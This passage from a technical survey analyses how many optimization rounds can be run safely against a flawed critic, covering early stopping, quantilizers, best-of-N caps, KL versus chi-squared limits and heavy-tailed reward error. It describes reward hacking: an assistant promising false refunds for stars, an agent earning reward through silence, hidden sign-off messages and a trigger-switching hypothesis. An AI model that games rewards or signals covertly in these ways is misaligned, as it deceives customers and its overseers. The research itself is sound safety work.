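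Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared ridge regression with stopped gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. They set $\lambda$ to $1/t$, where $t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Both methods shrink the ordinary least-squares answer, especially for combinations of features that vary little in the data. For a combination with variance $s$, ridge regression keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the answer, and stopped descent keeps $1 - e^{-ts}$. These fractions are similar but not identical. They are 9.1% and 9.5% when $ts$ is 0.1, and 50% and 63% when $ts$ is 1.

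Ali and colleagues proved that, at every stopping time, the expected squared error in the weights under stopped descent is at most 1.6862 times the error under ridge regression. If the analyst tunes both methods optimally and averages the error over a suitable range of true weights, the ratio is between 1 and 1.2147. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the largest ratio was 1.2164, and the best errors of the two methods differed by less than half a percent.

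Soft rounds against fixed scores exactly match a penalty because the expected score is a linear function of the action probabilities. Its slope is the same at every policy, so the updates from successive rounds add up. In regression, the slope flattens as the fit improves. Ali and colleagues show that stopped descent still solves a penalized problem exactly, but with a different penalty for each combination of features. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the comparison from gradient descent to mirror descent, the wider family that includes soft rounds, though with looser inequalities.

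Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, show without assuming tiny steps that, for general data and any schedule of step sizes, stopping gives the solution to some generalized ridge problem. Stopping early improves predictions for only some schedules, however. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that with comparable settings, the error of stopped descent is always within a constant factor of ridge regression's, but ridge regression can do far worse than stopped descent, even with the best penalty.

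Early stopping and penalization match less closely outside least squares. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a yes or no. They found that, across a broad class of smooth problems that includes this one, the stopped and penalized solutions can differ in size by a factor of up to 3.415 and in direction by up to 45 degrees. When the model has more parameters than data points, the distance between the two solutions can grow without limit in the worst case. Their guarantee also depends on a stopping time that an analyst could calculate only by knowing the true parameters.

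The difference between early stopping and a penalty is easier to see in neural networks. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, trained an image classifier on data with 20% of the labels wrong. As they weakened the penalty, the test error fell, rose and fell again, reaching the same lowest level twice. Without a penalty, the error also rose and fell over training time, but it reached its lowest level only once. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, offer a geometric explanation for networks that learn new features during training. They argue that early stopping corresponds to a penalty on the length of the path training has taken, while ridge penalties measure the straight-line distance from a fixed point. The two measures can differ because a curved path can be long and still end close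 to its start.

For a large neural policy, the penalty of $1/(\eta T)$ per nat is a useful ideal, but a developer can't rely on it without measuring. The exact result assumes that a round can set the probabilities in each situation separately, whereas adjusting a network for one customer's message also changes its replies to others.

Early stopping in statistics also protects against a different problem, fitting a model to noise, and fresh data can reveal whether the analyst stopped at a good time. But if customers reliably give five stars for false refunds, fresh ratings will favour false refunds too.

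### Anchored and re-centred rounds

The soft rounds described so far are *re-centred updates*, which limit movement only relative to the previous round's policy. An *anchored update* penalizes or limits movement relative to the original demonstrator. If the scores are fixed, every purely anchored round solves the same problem and produces the same policy, so rounds after the first have no further effect.

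Developers can also combine the two. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) has an update for conversational models with both kinds of penalty:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_0^{\,\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t^{\,1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the update pulls towards the demonstrator. When $\alpha = 0$, the update is purely re-centred. When $\alpha\eta = 1$, the previous policy drops out of the formula and the update is purely anchored. The next table applies all three versions to the clerk's false promise, with $\eta = 1$ and fixed scores, and again gives the probability of B.

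| Rounds | Re-centred ($\alpha = 0$) | Combined ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Anchored ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.47 | 0.027 |
| 100 | over 0.9999 | 0.60 | 0.027 |

The combined version approaches $\pi_0 e^{Q/\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, this is the same policy that five re-centred rounds produce, but further rounds cannot push the assistant past it. The strength of the anchor therefore limits optimization here, as the cap does for re-centred rounds.

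Anchored rounds can also converge when the critic re-evaluates each new policy. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that repeated evaluation and improvement converge when both include a KL penalty relative to a fixed policy and the number of actions is finite. They converge to the policy with the highest value after the penalty is subtracted. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) covers critics that compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one. The target is then an equilibrium, a policy that no alternative beats when the penalty applies to both. For a small enough step size $\eta$, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy by at most $1 - \eta\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.1, less than a tenth of the initial divergence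 remains after 22 rounds.

The policy that repeated rounds converge to can still be far from the demonstrator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO, a method that trains language models by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same question. With a fixed reference model as the anchor, the success rate on each question follows a recursion over rounds. If the rate converges, it converges to a fixed point of the recursion, whose value depends on how often the reference model succeeded. There may be several fixed points, almost always including a success rate of 1. If success means passing a faulty test, a policy that always passes may have little in common with the demonstrator.

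The anchor also has to stay the same from one training run to the next. If a developer anchors each run to the model that the previous run produced, the anchor stays fixed within a run but shifts between runs, so the policy can keep moving away from the clerk.

### One large step or several small ones

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, aim to separate a policy's total movement from the number of steps it takes. They call the sum of the step sizes the *horizon*, which corresponds to $\eta T$ above, and the number of steps the *depth*. A developer can split a fixed horizon into more steps, or extend the horizon by adding steps of the same size. Choi, Cho and Hong re-centre their steps, but they mostly measure movement by squared distance between actions, which suits a robot whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint.

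With this measure, the product no longer settles everything, even if the critic never changes. Choi and colleagues prove it with a small example. Take a point with two coordinates, starting at $(1,1)$, and a cost of $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2)$ to reduce. One step of size $h$ ends at

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+h},\; \frac{1}{1+2h}\right).$$

Two steps of size 1 end at $(1/4, 1/9)$. A single step brings the first coordinate to $1/4$ only if $h = 3$, which brings the second to $1/7$. No single step of any size ends at $(1/4, 1/9)$ or arbitrarily close to it, because the second of the two steps starts from a new point, where the balance between the two slopes has changed.

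Over a short horizon, splitting one step into several changes the endpoint only slightly. A single step of 0.1 ends at about $(0.909, 0.833)$, and two steps of 0.05 end at about $(0.907, 0.826)$. Choi and colleagues show that, for smooth problems, the main part of the movement depends only on the horizon, while splitting affects a smaller part that grows with the square of the horizon. With a fixed depth and a short enough horizon, splitting into $K$ steps also divides the leading error, relative to a smooth continuous path, by $K$.

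Choi and colleagues then tested depth on nine D4RL tasks, which use a simulated half-cheetah, hopper or walker. Each robot had one dataset of medium quality, one of experience gathered while a policy was still learning, and one from an expert. The baseline was TD3+BC, which balances the critic's score against squared distance from the recorded actions. The deeper versions trained a chain of two, three or four networks, with the first tied to the data and each later one to its predecessor. They used only the last network for the final test. The researchers tried 18 horizons from 0.05 to 40, with four training runs for each setting.

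| Depth | Mean score, horizon up to 1.5 | Above 1.5, up to 10 | Above 10, up to 40 | Results below 20 when horizon is above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 | 53.7% |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 | 41.7% |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 | 35.2% |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 | 25.0% |

At short horizons, depth (the number of steps) made little difference. In the middle range, four small steps scored nearly twice as much as one large step with the same horizon. Over all horizons above 1.5, depth four beat the baseline on eight of the nine tasks, all except the half-cheetah with medium data. Average performance still fell at every depth when the horizon became very long.

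These results are evidence against a cap that limits only the number of rounds. A developer could comply with a cap of one by taking a single large step, which on most of these tasks produced a worse policy than four smaller steps over the same horizon. Adding steps without shrinking them could also help. At a step size of 0.1, two steps averaged 67.9 and one averaged 62.6, though the second step also doubled the horizon.

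Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between the three ranges after seeing the results, which may make the deeper chains look better than they are. As a check, they chose the best horizon for each method on two of the robots and tested it on the third. Depth four averaged 78.4 and the baseline 74.8. Depth four beat the baseline by 17.1 points on the hopper and 2.8 on the walker, but trailed it by 8.9 on the half-cheetah.

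It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from re-centring, because a deeper chain changes the critic's training as well as the route to the final policy. At a fixed horizon, a deeper chain gives its first network a smaller step, and the critic learns its values by assuming that this network will choose the next action. In a separate comparison at matched horizons, the first network in a four-step chain stayed closer to the recorded actions than the baseline did, but the last network was typically more than a third farther from them than the first. Measuring only the first network's distance would therefore underestimate how far the deployed policy had moved.

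To isolate the effect of re-centring, Choi and colleagues ran two versions of the four-step chain with the same step size and number of network updates. In the re-centred version, each later network stayed tied to its predecessor. In the other, the second, third and fourth networks all stayed tied to the first. Across the nine tasks and three horizons, the re-centred version scored 0.73 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 10.6 points lower to 8.1 points higher. The effect varied widely between tasks. Re-centring raised the score by 24.9 points on the hopper with medium data and lowered it by 32.8 on the half-cheetah with expert data. In two half-cheetah runs they examined more closely, the second network performed badly at horizons of 7 and 10. The version with the fixed anchor then recovered, while the re-centred version got worse with each further step.

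They also tried chains with a critic trained independently of the policy, which removes the complication of the first network. Deeper chains also helped on some tasks here. But with expert data for the hopper and half-cheetah, at a horizon of 1.5, one form of single-step policy scored well while the deeper chains built on it collapsed.

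## Deriving a cap from a limit on departure from the demonstrator

A developer can set the cap by deciding how far the assistant may depart from the clerk and working out how many rounds that allows. Suppose the clerk has a very small chance of doing something that ruins the shop. If the assistant is never more than a thousand times as likely as the clerk to do any particular thing, it is at most a thousand times as likely to ruin the shop. This is the best argument for treating a cap as a principled limit, because it works however bad the critic is.

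### From a tolerable risk to a number of rounds

Suppose that no round makes any outcome more than $c$ times as probable as it was under the previous policy. An outcome here means everything the assistant does in one task. Two rounds then make an outcome at most $c^2$ times as probable, and $k$ rounds at most $c^k$ times:

$$\pi_k(x) \;\le\; c^k\, \pi_0(x) \quad \text{for every outcome } x.$$

The number of times more likely the improved policy makes an outcome, $\pi_k(x)/\pi_0(x)$, is the *density ratio*. A limit that holds for every outcome also holds for all the disastrous outcomes taken together. If the demonstrator causes a disaster with probability $\varepsilon$, and the developer will tolerate a probability of $d$, it is enough that $c^k\varepsilon \le d$. The cap is therefore the largest whole number $k$ for which

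$$k \;\le\; \frac{\log(d/\varepsilon)}{\log c}.$$

Suppose the clerk's risk is one in a million per task and the tolerable risk is one in a thousand. The rounds together may then multiply the risk by at most 1,000. If each round can at most double a probability, the cap is nine rounds, because nine doublings multiply it by 512 and ten by 1,024. If each round can multiply a probability by up to ten, the cap is three.

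The calculation doesn't require listing the possible disasters in advance, and it holds even if the critic gives them its highest scores. Steve Byrnes's example of choosing among five plans uses the same calculation, with $c = 5$ and a starting risk of 1%.

Greedy rounds have no usable $c$, since one greedy round can raise an action's probability from one in a million to 1. An exponential soft round, described earlier, multiplies any probability by at most $\exp(\eta R)$, where $R$ is the range of the scores. The condition becomes $k\eta R \le \ln(d/\varepsilon)$, where the right side is 6.9 in the example. As before, this limits the product of the step size and the number of rounds.

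The limit also applies to good outcomes. If the clerk would find a brilliant solution once in a million tasks, the capped assistant will find it at most once in a thousand. The approach suits tasks that a lucky human could do well, but offers little for tasks that no human could do.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer is the one-round case. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. With $q = 0.1$, it discards the worst-scoring nine tenths of the clerk's behaviour and makes each remaining action ten times as probable. In general, the factor is $c = 1/q$, which *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma.

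According to MIRI, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the demonstrator, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best policy with a guarantee of this kind. The guarantee has to hold for every possible cost, including one that falls entirely on a single action, so no action may become more than $1/q$ times as probable as it is under the demonstrator. A quantilizer scores highest within that limit by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the maximum until the probabilities add up to 1.

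The guarantee also answers the objection that an agent aiming only to do well enough might do so by building an unrestricted optimizer. The guarantee covers that action like any other, so if the clerk would almost never build one, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

If the critic's ranking stays the same and no actions tie, repeating the process is equivalent to running it once with a smaller $q$. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, and three rounds with $q = 0.1$ give the same policy as one with $q = 0.001$.

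### Keeping the best of several drafts

The glossary entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design that could be built. A more practical related method is *best-of-N* selection, in which the assistant keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ drafts. Byrnes's choice among five plans is an example with $N = 5$. In general, $c = N$.

For a second round, the developer trains a new policy to reproduce the selected drafts, then selects among $N$ drafts from that policy. Suppose the copying is perfect and the scorer doesn't change. Each draft in the second round is already the best of $N$ drafts by the clerk, so the winner is the best of $N^2$. After $k$ rounds, it is the best of $N^k$.

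This makes it possible to calculate the KL divergence exactly. Write $M$ for $N^k$, and let $u$ be a draft's rank among the clerk's drafts, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The chance that all $M$ drafts rank below $u$ is $u^M$, so the density ratio at rank $u$ is $Mu^{M-1}$, which reaches $M$ at the very top. Averaging its logarithm over the selected drafts gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log M - \frac{M-1}{M} = k\log N - 1 + N^{-k}.$$

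The next table applies the cap formula to the same risks as before, one in a million for the clerk and one in a thousand for the assistant.

| Drafts per round | Cap | Equivalent single selection | Disaster risk at most | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 rounds | best of 512 | 1 in 1,953 | 5.24 |
| 4 | 4 rounds | best of 256 | 1 in 3,906 | 4.55 |
| 16 | 2 rounds | best of 256 | 1 in 3,906 | 4.55 |

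Four rounds with four drafts each produce the same policy as two rounds with sixteen, or one round that keeps the best of 256. Splitting the selection into rounds takes less compute but doesn't make the policy safer. If the scorer changes between rounds, the policies are no longer identical, but the limit of $N^k$ still holds.

### Long tasks use up the limit quickly

So far, the limit on each round has applied to the probability of a whole task. Many training methods instead limit how much the policy can change at each decision, and those changes compound over the task. Suppose a round can make any single decision at most 1.1 times as probable. After five rounds, one decision can be at most 1.61 times as probable as it was at the start, but a particular sequence of 20 decisions can be $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as probable. A one-in-a-million disaster that needs all 20 decisions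 could then happen 1.4% of the time.

The total stays below 1,000 only if the number of rounds times the number of decisions is at most 72. That allows three rounds for a task of 20 decisions and none for a task of 100.

This worst case matters only if the harm depends on a combination of decisions. If each reply does separate damage and doesn't affect what comes next, the expected total is at most 1.61 times what the clerk would have caused. But choices that are harmless individually can combine into something harmful. Suppose the clerk ends half of all replies with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes". An assistant that chooses the sign-off for a reply only doubles the probability of the one it picks. Over 20 replies, though, it could use the sign-offs to spell out a 20-bit message that the clerk would have produced about one time in a million. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases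 that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

Selecting repeatedly during a task also differs from repeating rounds of training. In Vanessa Kosoy's scheme, which Byrnes was describing, the system returns to the human's own policy every hour before selecting again. Suppose the human has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in any hour, whatever has happened before, and the system chooses among four plans. The system's risk is then at most four in a million per hour. Over 100 hours, it is at most 400 in a million, compared with 100 in a million for the human. Four rounds of training, each multiplying the limit by four, would raise it to 256 in a million per hour, or about 2.6% over 100 hours.

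The hourly totals cover only disasters that happen within a single hour. In an online discussion of Kosoy's proposals, a commenter illustrated the earlier worry about repeated selection with an imagined system that places enormous value on "turning off the stars". The system could judge every small action by whether it led to that goal, and reach it through actions that all seemed acceptable to people.

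Kosoy replied that the commenter had misunderstood the scheme. In each hour, the system optimizes only for how the user will evaluate the situation at the end of that hour. It doesn't plan towards a distant goal while keeping each hour's behaviour close to a human's. The commenter accepted the correction, but pointed out that the scheme then depends heavily on the user's evaluations.

Kosoy's reply is about what the scores reward and doesn't change the arithmetic. A sequence of 100 hourly plans can still become up to $4^{100}$ times as probable. The scheme is safer than this worst case only if the user's evaluations don't repeatedly favour plans that contribute to the same slow-moving disaster.

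### How rare the clerk's disasters are

The cap formula needs a value for $\varepsilon$, and ordinary records can't establish a very small one. If a clerk has sent $n$ replies without a disaster, the usual 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million disaster-free replies, which is 240 years of work for a clerk who answers 50 messages a day, 250 days a year.

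Ten years of clean records would support a limit of about 24 in a million. The rounds could then multiply the risk by only about 42, which reduces the caps in the table from nine, four and two to five, two and one. Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large error in $\varepsilon$ changes the cap by only a few rounds. But if the clerk is ten times as dangerous as the developer believes, the limit on the assistant's risk is also ten times what the developer calculated.

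The clerk's rate also depends on the mail the clerk receives. Records from ordinary years contain little about how the clerk would respond to a fraudster, or to customers who have learned which phrases make the assistant grant a refund.

The guarantee has another gap, because it limits harm without protecting benefits that the critic misses. Suppose many of the clerk's replies have large effects that star ratings don't capture, and the good effects roughly cancel the bad. Selecting by stars could multiply the bad effects and lose the good ones. Carey calculates how much this matters. Call the part of the true reward that the critic misses the hidden reward. Suppose it averages at least $-L$ under the demonstrator and never exceeds $B$ for any action. Under a $q$-quantilizer, its average is then at least

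$$-\frac{L}{q} - \frac{(1-q)B}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the guarantee is $-10$ if the hidden reward is never positive, but $-55$ if it can be as high as 5. If the reward has no upper limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrator has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement learner made it lean until it fell over. In another, the learner trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The third rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the learner parked it on a hill instead of driving to the finish.

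The quantilizers got better true results than the reinforcement learners on all three tasks, but did not reliably beat plain imitation. Choosing from the top 1% of demonstrations helped substantially with the robot, while quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, and Carey notes that even there the guarantee did not strictly apply, because the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers.

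### Whether the imitation is as safe as the human

In practice, the rounds start from a trained imitation of the clerk, so the formula has to use the imitation's disaster rate, which can be much higher than the clerk's. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this can happen even when the imitation is good. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving low probability to things the human does, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things the human would never do. If the clerk never promises a false refund and the imitation does so in one of every thousand replies, the imitation is still almost perfect by the usual measure. Yet nine rounds of best-of-two selection could raise the rate of false promises to about 40%.

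Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the human behaves, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates by Bayes' rule. One hypothesis might be that the clerk always answers customers honestly. Another might be that the clerk does so until the first message in Icelandic arrives, then does whatever earns the most stars. If no message in Icelandic has arrived, both hypotheses fit the records equally well, and the imitator gives more weight to the first only because its program is shorter.

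If the rival takes $\Delta$ extra bits to write down, it keeps at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. When the Icelandic message arrives, the imitator gives the star-maximizing behaviour roughly that probability, however honest the clerk is. A policy can therefore make the behaviour certain by multiplying its probability by at most about $2^\Delta$. More records help very little, because as records accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

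The looser the limit, the more this threatens a cap. A factor of 1,000 allows about 10 bits. The switch in the proof has to include a program that searches for a high-reward policy, which would probably take many more bits, so the theorem doesn't show that a thousandfold cap would fail. A limit that applies separately to each decision is more vulnerable because the bits add up. A factor of 1.61 per decision allows almost 690 bits over a thousand decisions.

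Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was an automatic classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were. The base model supplied the student's replies and was the policy the agent had to stay close to. The researchers gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and built the network so that the agent could not exceed it.

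The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a safe way to keep scoring. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowance early on to establish the pattern of silence, and each further silence then used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it could stay silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

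Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations such a model learned from has a teacher who keeps answering a friendly student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitation while moving more than 10 nats from the people it imitated. The budgets of 10 and 20 nats were both larger than the 4.55 to 5.24 nats in the best-of-N table, so the experiment doesn't test caps that tight. It does support setting a limit for the whole task. When the researchers lengthened conversations but kept the total budget the same, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

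Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Because the hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the set contains the true description of the human. If it does, no action is more probable under the imitator than under the human. A limit on the density ratio relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the human, so the cap formula works again.

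The imitator asks for help less and less often over time, but nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no good approximation. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, though they hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Developers who train language models on human preferences have usually limited KL divergence, because it is easy to calculate. But a limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a limit on the density ratio. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over what the new policy does, so a huge ratio on an outcome the new policy rarely produces adds very little.

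Nine rounds of best-of-two selection give the assistant a KL divergence of 5.24 nats from the clerk and keep the risk of disaster below one in 1,953. A different policy with the same divergence could cause a disaster 43% of the time. A developer who limited only the KL divergence would have to keep it below about 0.006 nats to guarantee a risk below one in a thousand, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

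The problem gets worse if the critic occasionally makes enormous mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence and achieving no more true value than it does.

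Suppose the chance that a draft's error exceeds $t$ points is $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1. Each policy in this table makes extreme errors slightly less rare, which raises the average score by about 150 points entirely through errors.

| Error threshold | Clerk's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | Density ratio | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 10% | $10^8$ | 1.75 |
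| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1% | $10^{10}$ | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.01% | $10^{14}$ | 0.003 |

As the errors become more extreme, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while the density ratio grows without limit. A cap on rounds that limits the ratio to 1,000 rules out all three policies. Under that cap, the average error can't exceed 15 points, compared with 1.5 for the clerk.

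However, the cap doesn't make the extra rounds worthwhile. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold, which is equivalent to a quantilizer. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it started, because nearly all the highest-scoring actions owe their scores to error. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising instead.

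Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from Starling. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a departure of more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and other critics may have heavier tails. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed. Errors may also depend on the true value, in which case a light tail does not guarantee a good result.

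### A limit based on how well the critic tracks the true objective

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which penalizes large density ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. It is the average of the density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from about 10 million to 10 billion down the table, while the KL divergence falls.

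Their guarantee replaces the clerk's disaster rate with the correlation $r$ between the proxy reward and the true reward, measured on the demonstrator's behaviour. If $r$ is positive and the new policy does only things the demonstrator sometimes does, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the demonstrator. When the bracket is positive, the new policy is better on average than the demonstrator.

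This gives a second way to derive a cap. For the best of $M$ drafts, the chi-squared divergence is $(M-1)^2/(2M-1)$. If the clerk's scores are normally distributed and each reply is a separate task, the inequality guarantees an improvement only when the correlation exceeds the value in the last column.

| Rounds of best-of-two | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
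| 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 127 | 0.97 |

With a correlation of 0.7, the cap is three rounds. The assistant might keep improving after the third round, but the inequality no longer guarantees that it is better than the clerk. A cap of nine rounds, which satisfied the disaster limit discussed earlier, would require a correlation of 0.98.

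The two caps protect against different things. The cap based on correlation concerns average performance and could permit a small chance of ruin. It also requires knowing the correlation, which is hard to measure. A disaster that occurs once in a million replies but is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake can account for most of the variation in true reward. A sample of a few thousand replies will almost certainly not include it, so the measured correlation will be too high.

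For long tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches a situation and takes an action there, a distribution called its *occupancy measure*. Researchers usually compare only the choices the policies make in a given situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision made nearly the same choices as the original policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on choices alone can guarantee a true improvement.

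They trained policies on flawed rewards in five settings. In the diabetes simulation, the original policy scored −72.6 on the true reward (in thousands), and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered this to −599. Penalizing KL divergence from the original policy's choices gave −73.4, about the same as the original policy. A chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward itself.

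The researchers trained a language model to give single replies, a setting where the two ways of comparing policies coincide. Its score rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with the KL penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. All these figures use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward, and a developer with only the proxy could not have identified that strength.

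## More rounds against a critic that stays fixed

A limit on departure from the clerk holds however bad the critic is, but it doesn't show how many rounds are worth running. That depends on what repeated rounds do to the critic's mistakes. Developers often use one body of data, such as ten years of the clerk's correspondence, for every round. If actions have long-term consequences, they re-estimate the action values for each new policy from the same records. With language models, they may train a *reward model* once, on people's choices between pairs of replies, and then leave it unchanged. In both cases, a mistake that comes from the data remains in the next round.

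### How the same data can mislead later rounds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two problems. The first is *distribution shift*, which means that the further a policy moves from the demonstrator's, the less data there is for estimating its value. To measure this effect alone, they saved policies throughout training and fitted a new critic to each one, using fresh data from an imitation of the demonstrator. The new critics' errors tended to be larger for policies with a greater KL divergence from the demonstrator. A strong penalty on distance keeps these errors small, but it also keeps the policy so close to the demonstrator that the demonstrator's action values are about as useful as new ones.

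The other cause, *iterative error exploitation*, comes from using the same data again. Suppose the critic's estimate of the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is wrong by a fixed amount $\varepsilon(s,a)$. The estimated action values are then

$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The critic's errors act as a second reward added to the real one, and each round improves the policy on the sum of the two. These errors tend to be largest where records are scarce, so they can lead the policy toward behavior the demonstrator never showed.

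Suppose the shop has records of 20,000 complaints. The clerk settled 99% of them at once and referred the other 200 for a second look. The clerk then settled 198 of those and sent vouchers to the other two customers. Settling a complaint is worth 1 at either stage. A voucher is really worth 0, but both customers happened to be delighted, so the critic's estimate for a voucher is 4. The discount factor is 0.9.

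In the first evaluation, a voucher scores 4 at the second look and settling scores 1. Referring a new complaint scores $0.9 \times (0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 4)$, or 0.927, so settling at once is still better. After one greedy round, the assistant would send a voucher at every second look, but it never refers a complaint, so no customer gets one. In the next evaluation, every referred customer gets a voucher, which raises the score for referring to 3.6. After the second round, the assistant refers every complaint and sends every customer a voucher. Because of two lucky ratings, the critic predicts a value of 3.6 per complaint when the true value is 0.

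Brandfonbrener and colleagues found signs of the same process in the simulated half-cheetah. The critic used in training overestimated the policy's action values. Critics trained separately on fresh data did not have this bias, although their errors also grew as the policy moved away from the demonstrator.

### A grid where one round is best, and one where it isn't

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 15-by-15 grid. The top right corner gives a reward of 1 at every step. Squares along the left and bottom walls give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The demonstrator follows the optimal policy with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves at random. The learner has records of 100 walks of 100 steps each. It already knows where each move leads, so it only has to estimate the rewards.

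If the records contain four tries of a bad action at a wall, its estimated reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and about a one-in-six chance of being above zero. With many such actions, a few will almost certainly look good. In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues show, the policy after one round had the highest true value. Further rounds spread the overestimates to other squares.

They then changed only the demonstrator, replacing its optimal moves with moves down and to the left, towards the bad walls. Several rounds now did far better than one. The records covered the walls better, so the errors were smaller. The demonstrator also reached the good corner less often, so its action values gave little guidance to a learner far from that corner, and more rounds were needed to carry the information across the grid. The best number of rounds changed even though the true objective stayed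 the same.

### One round against several on simulated robots

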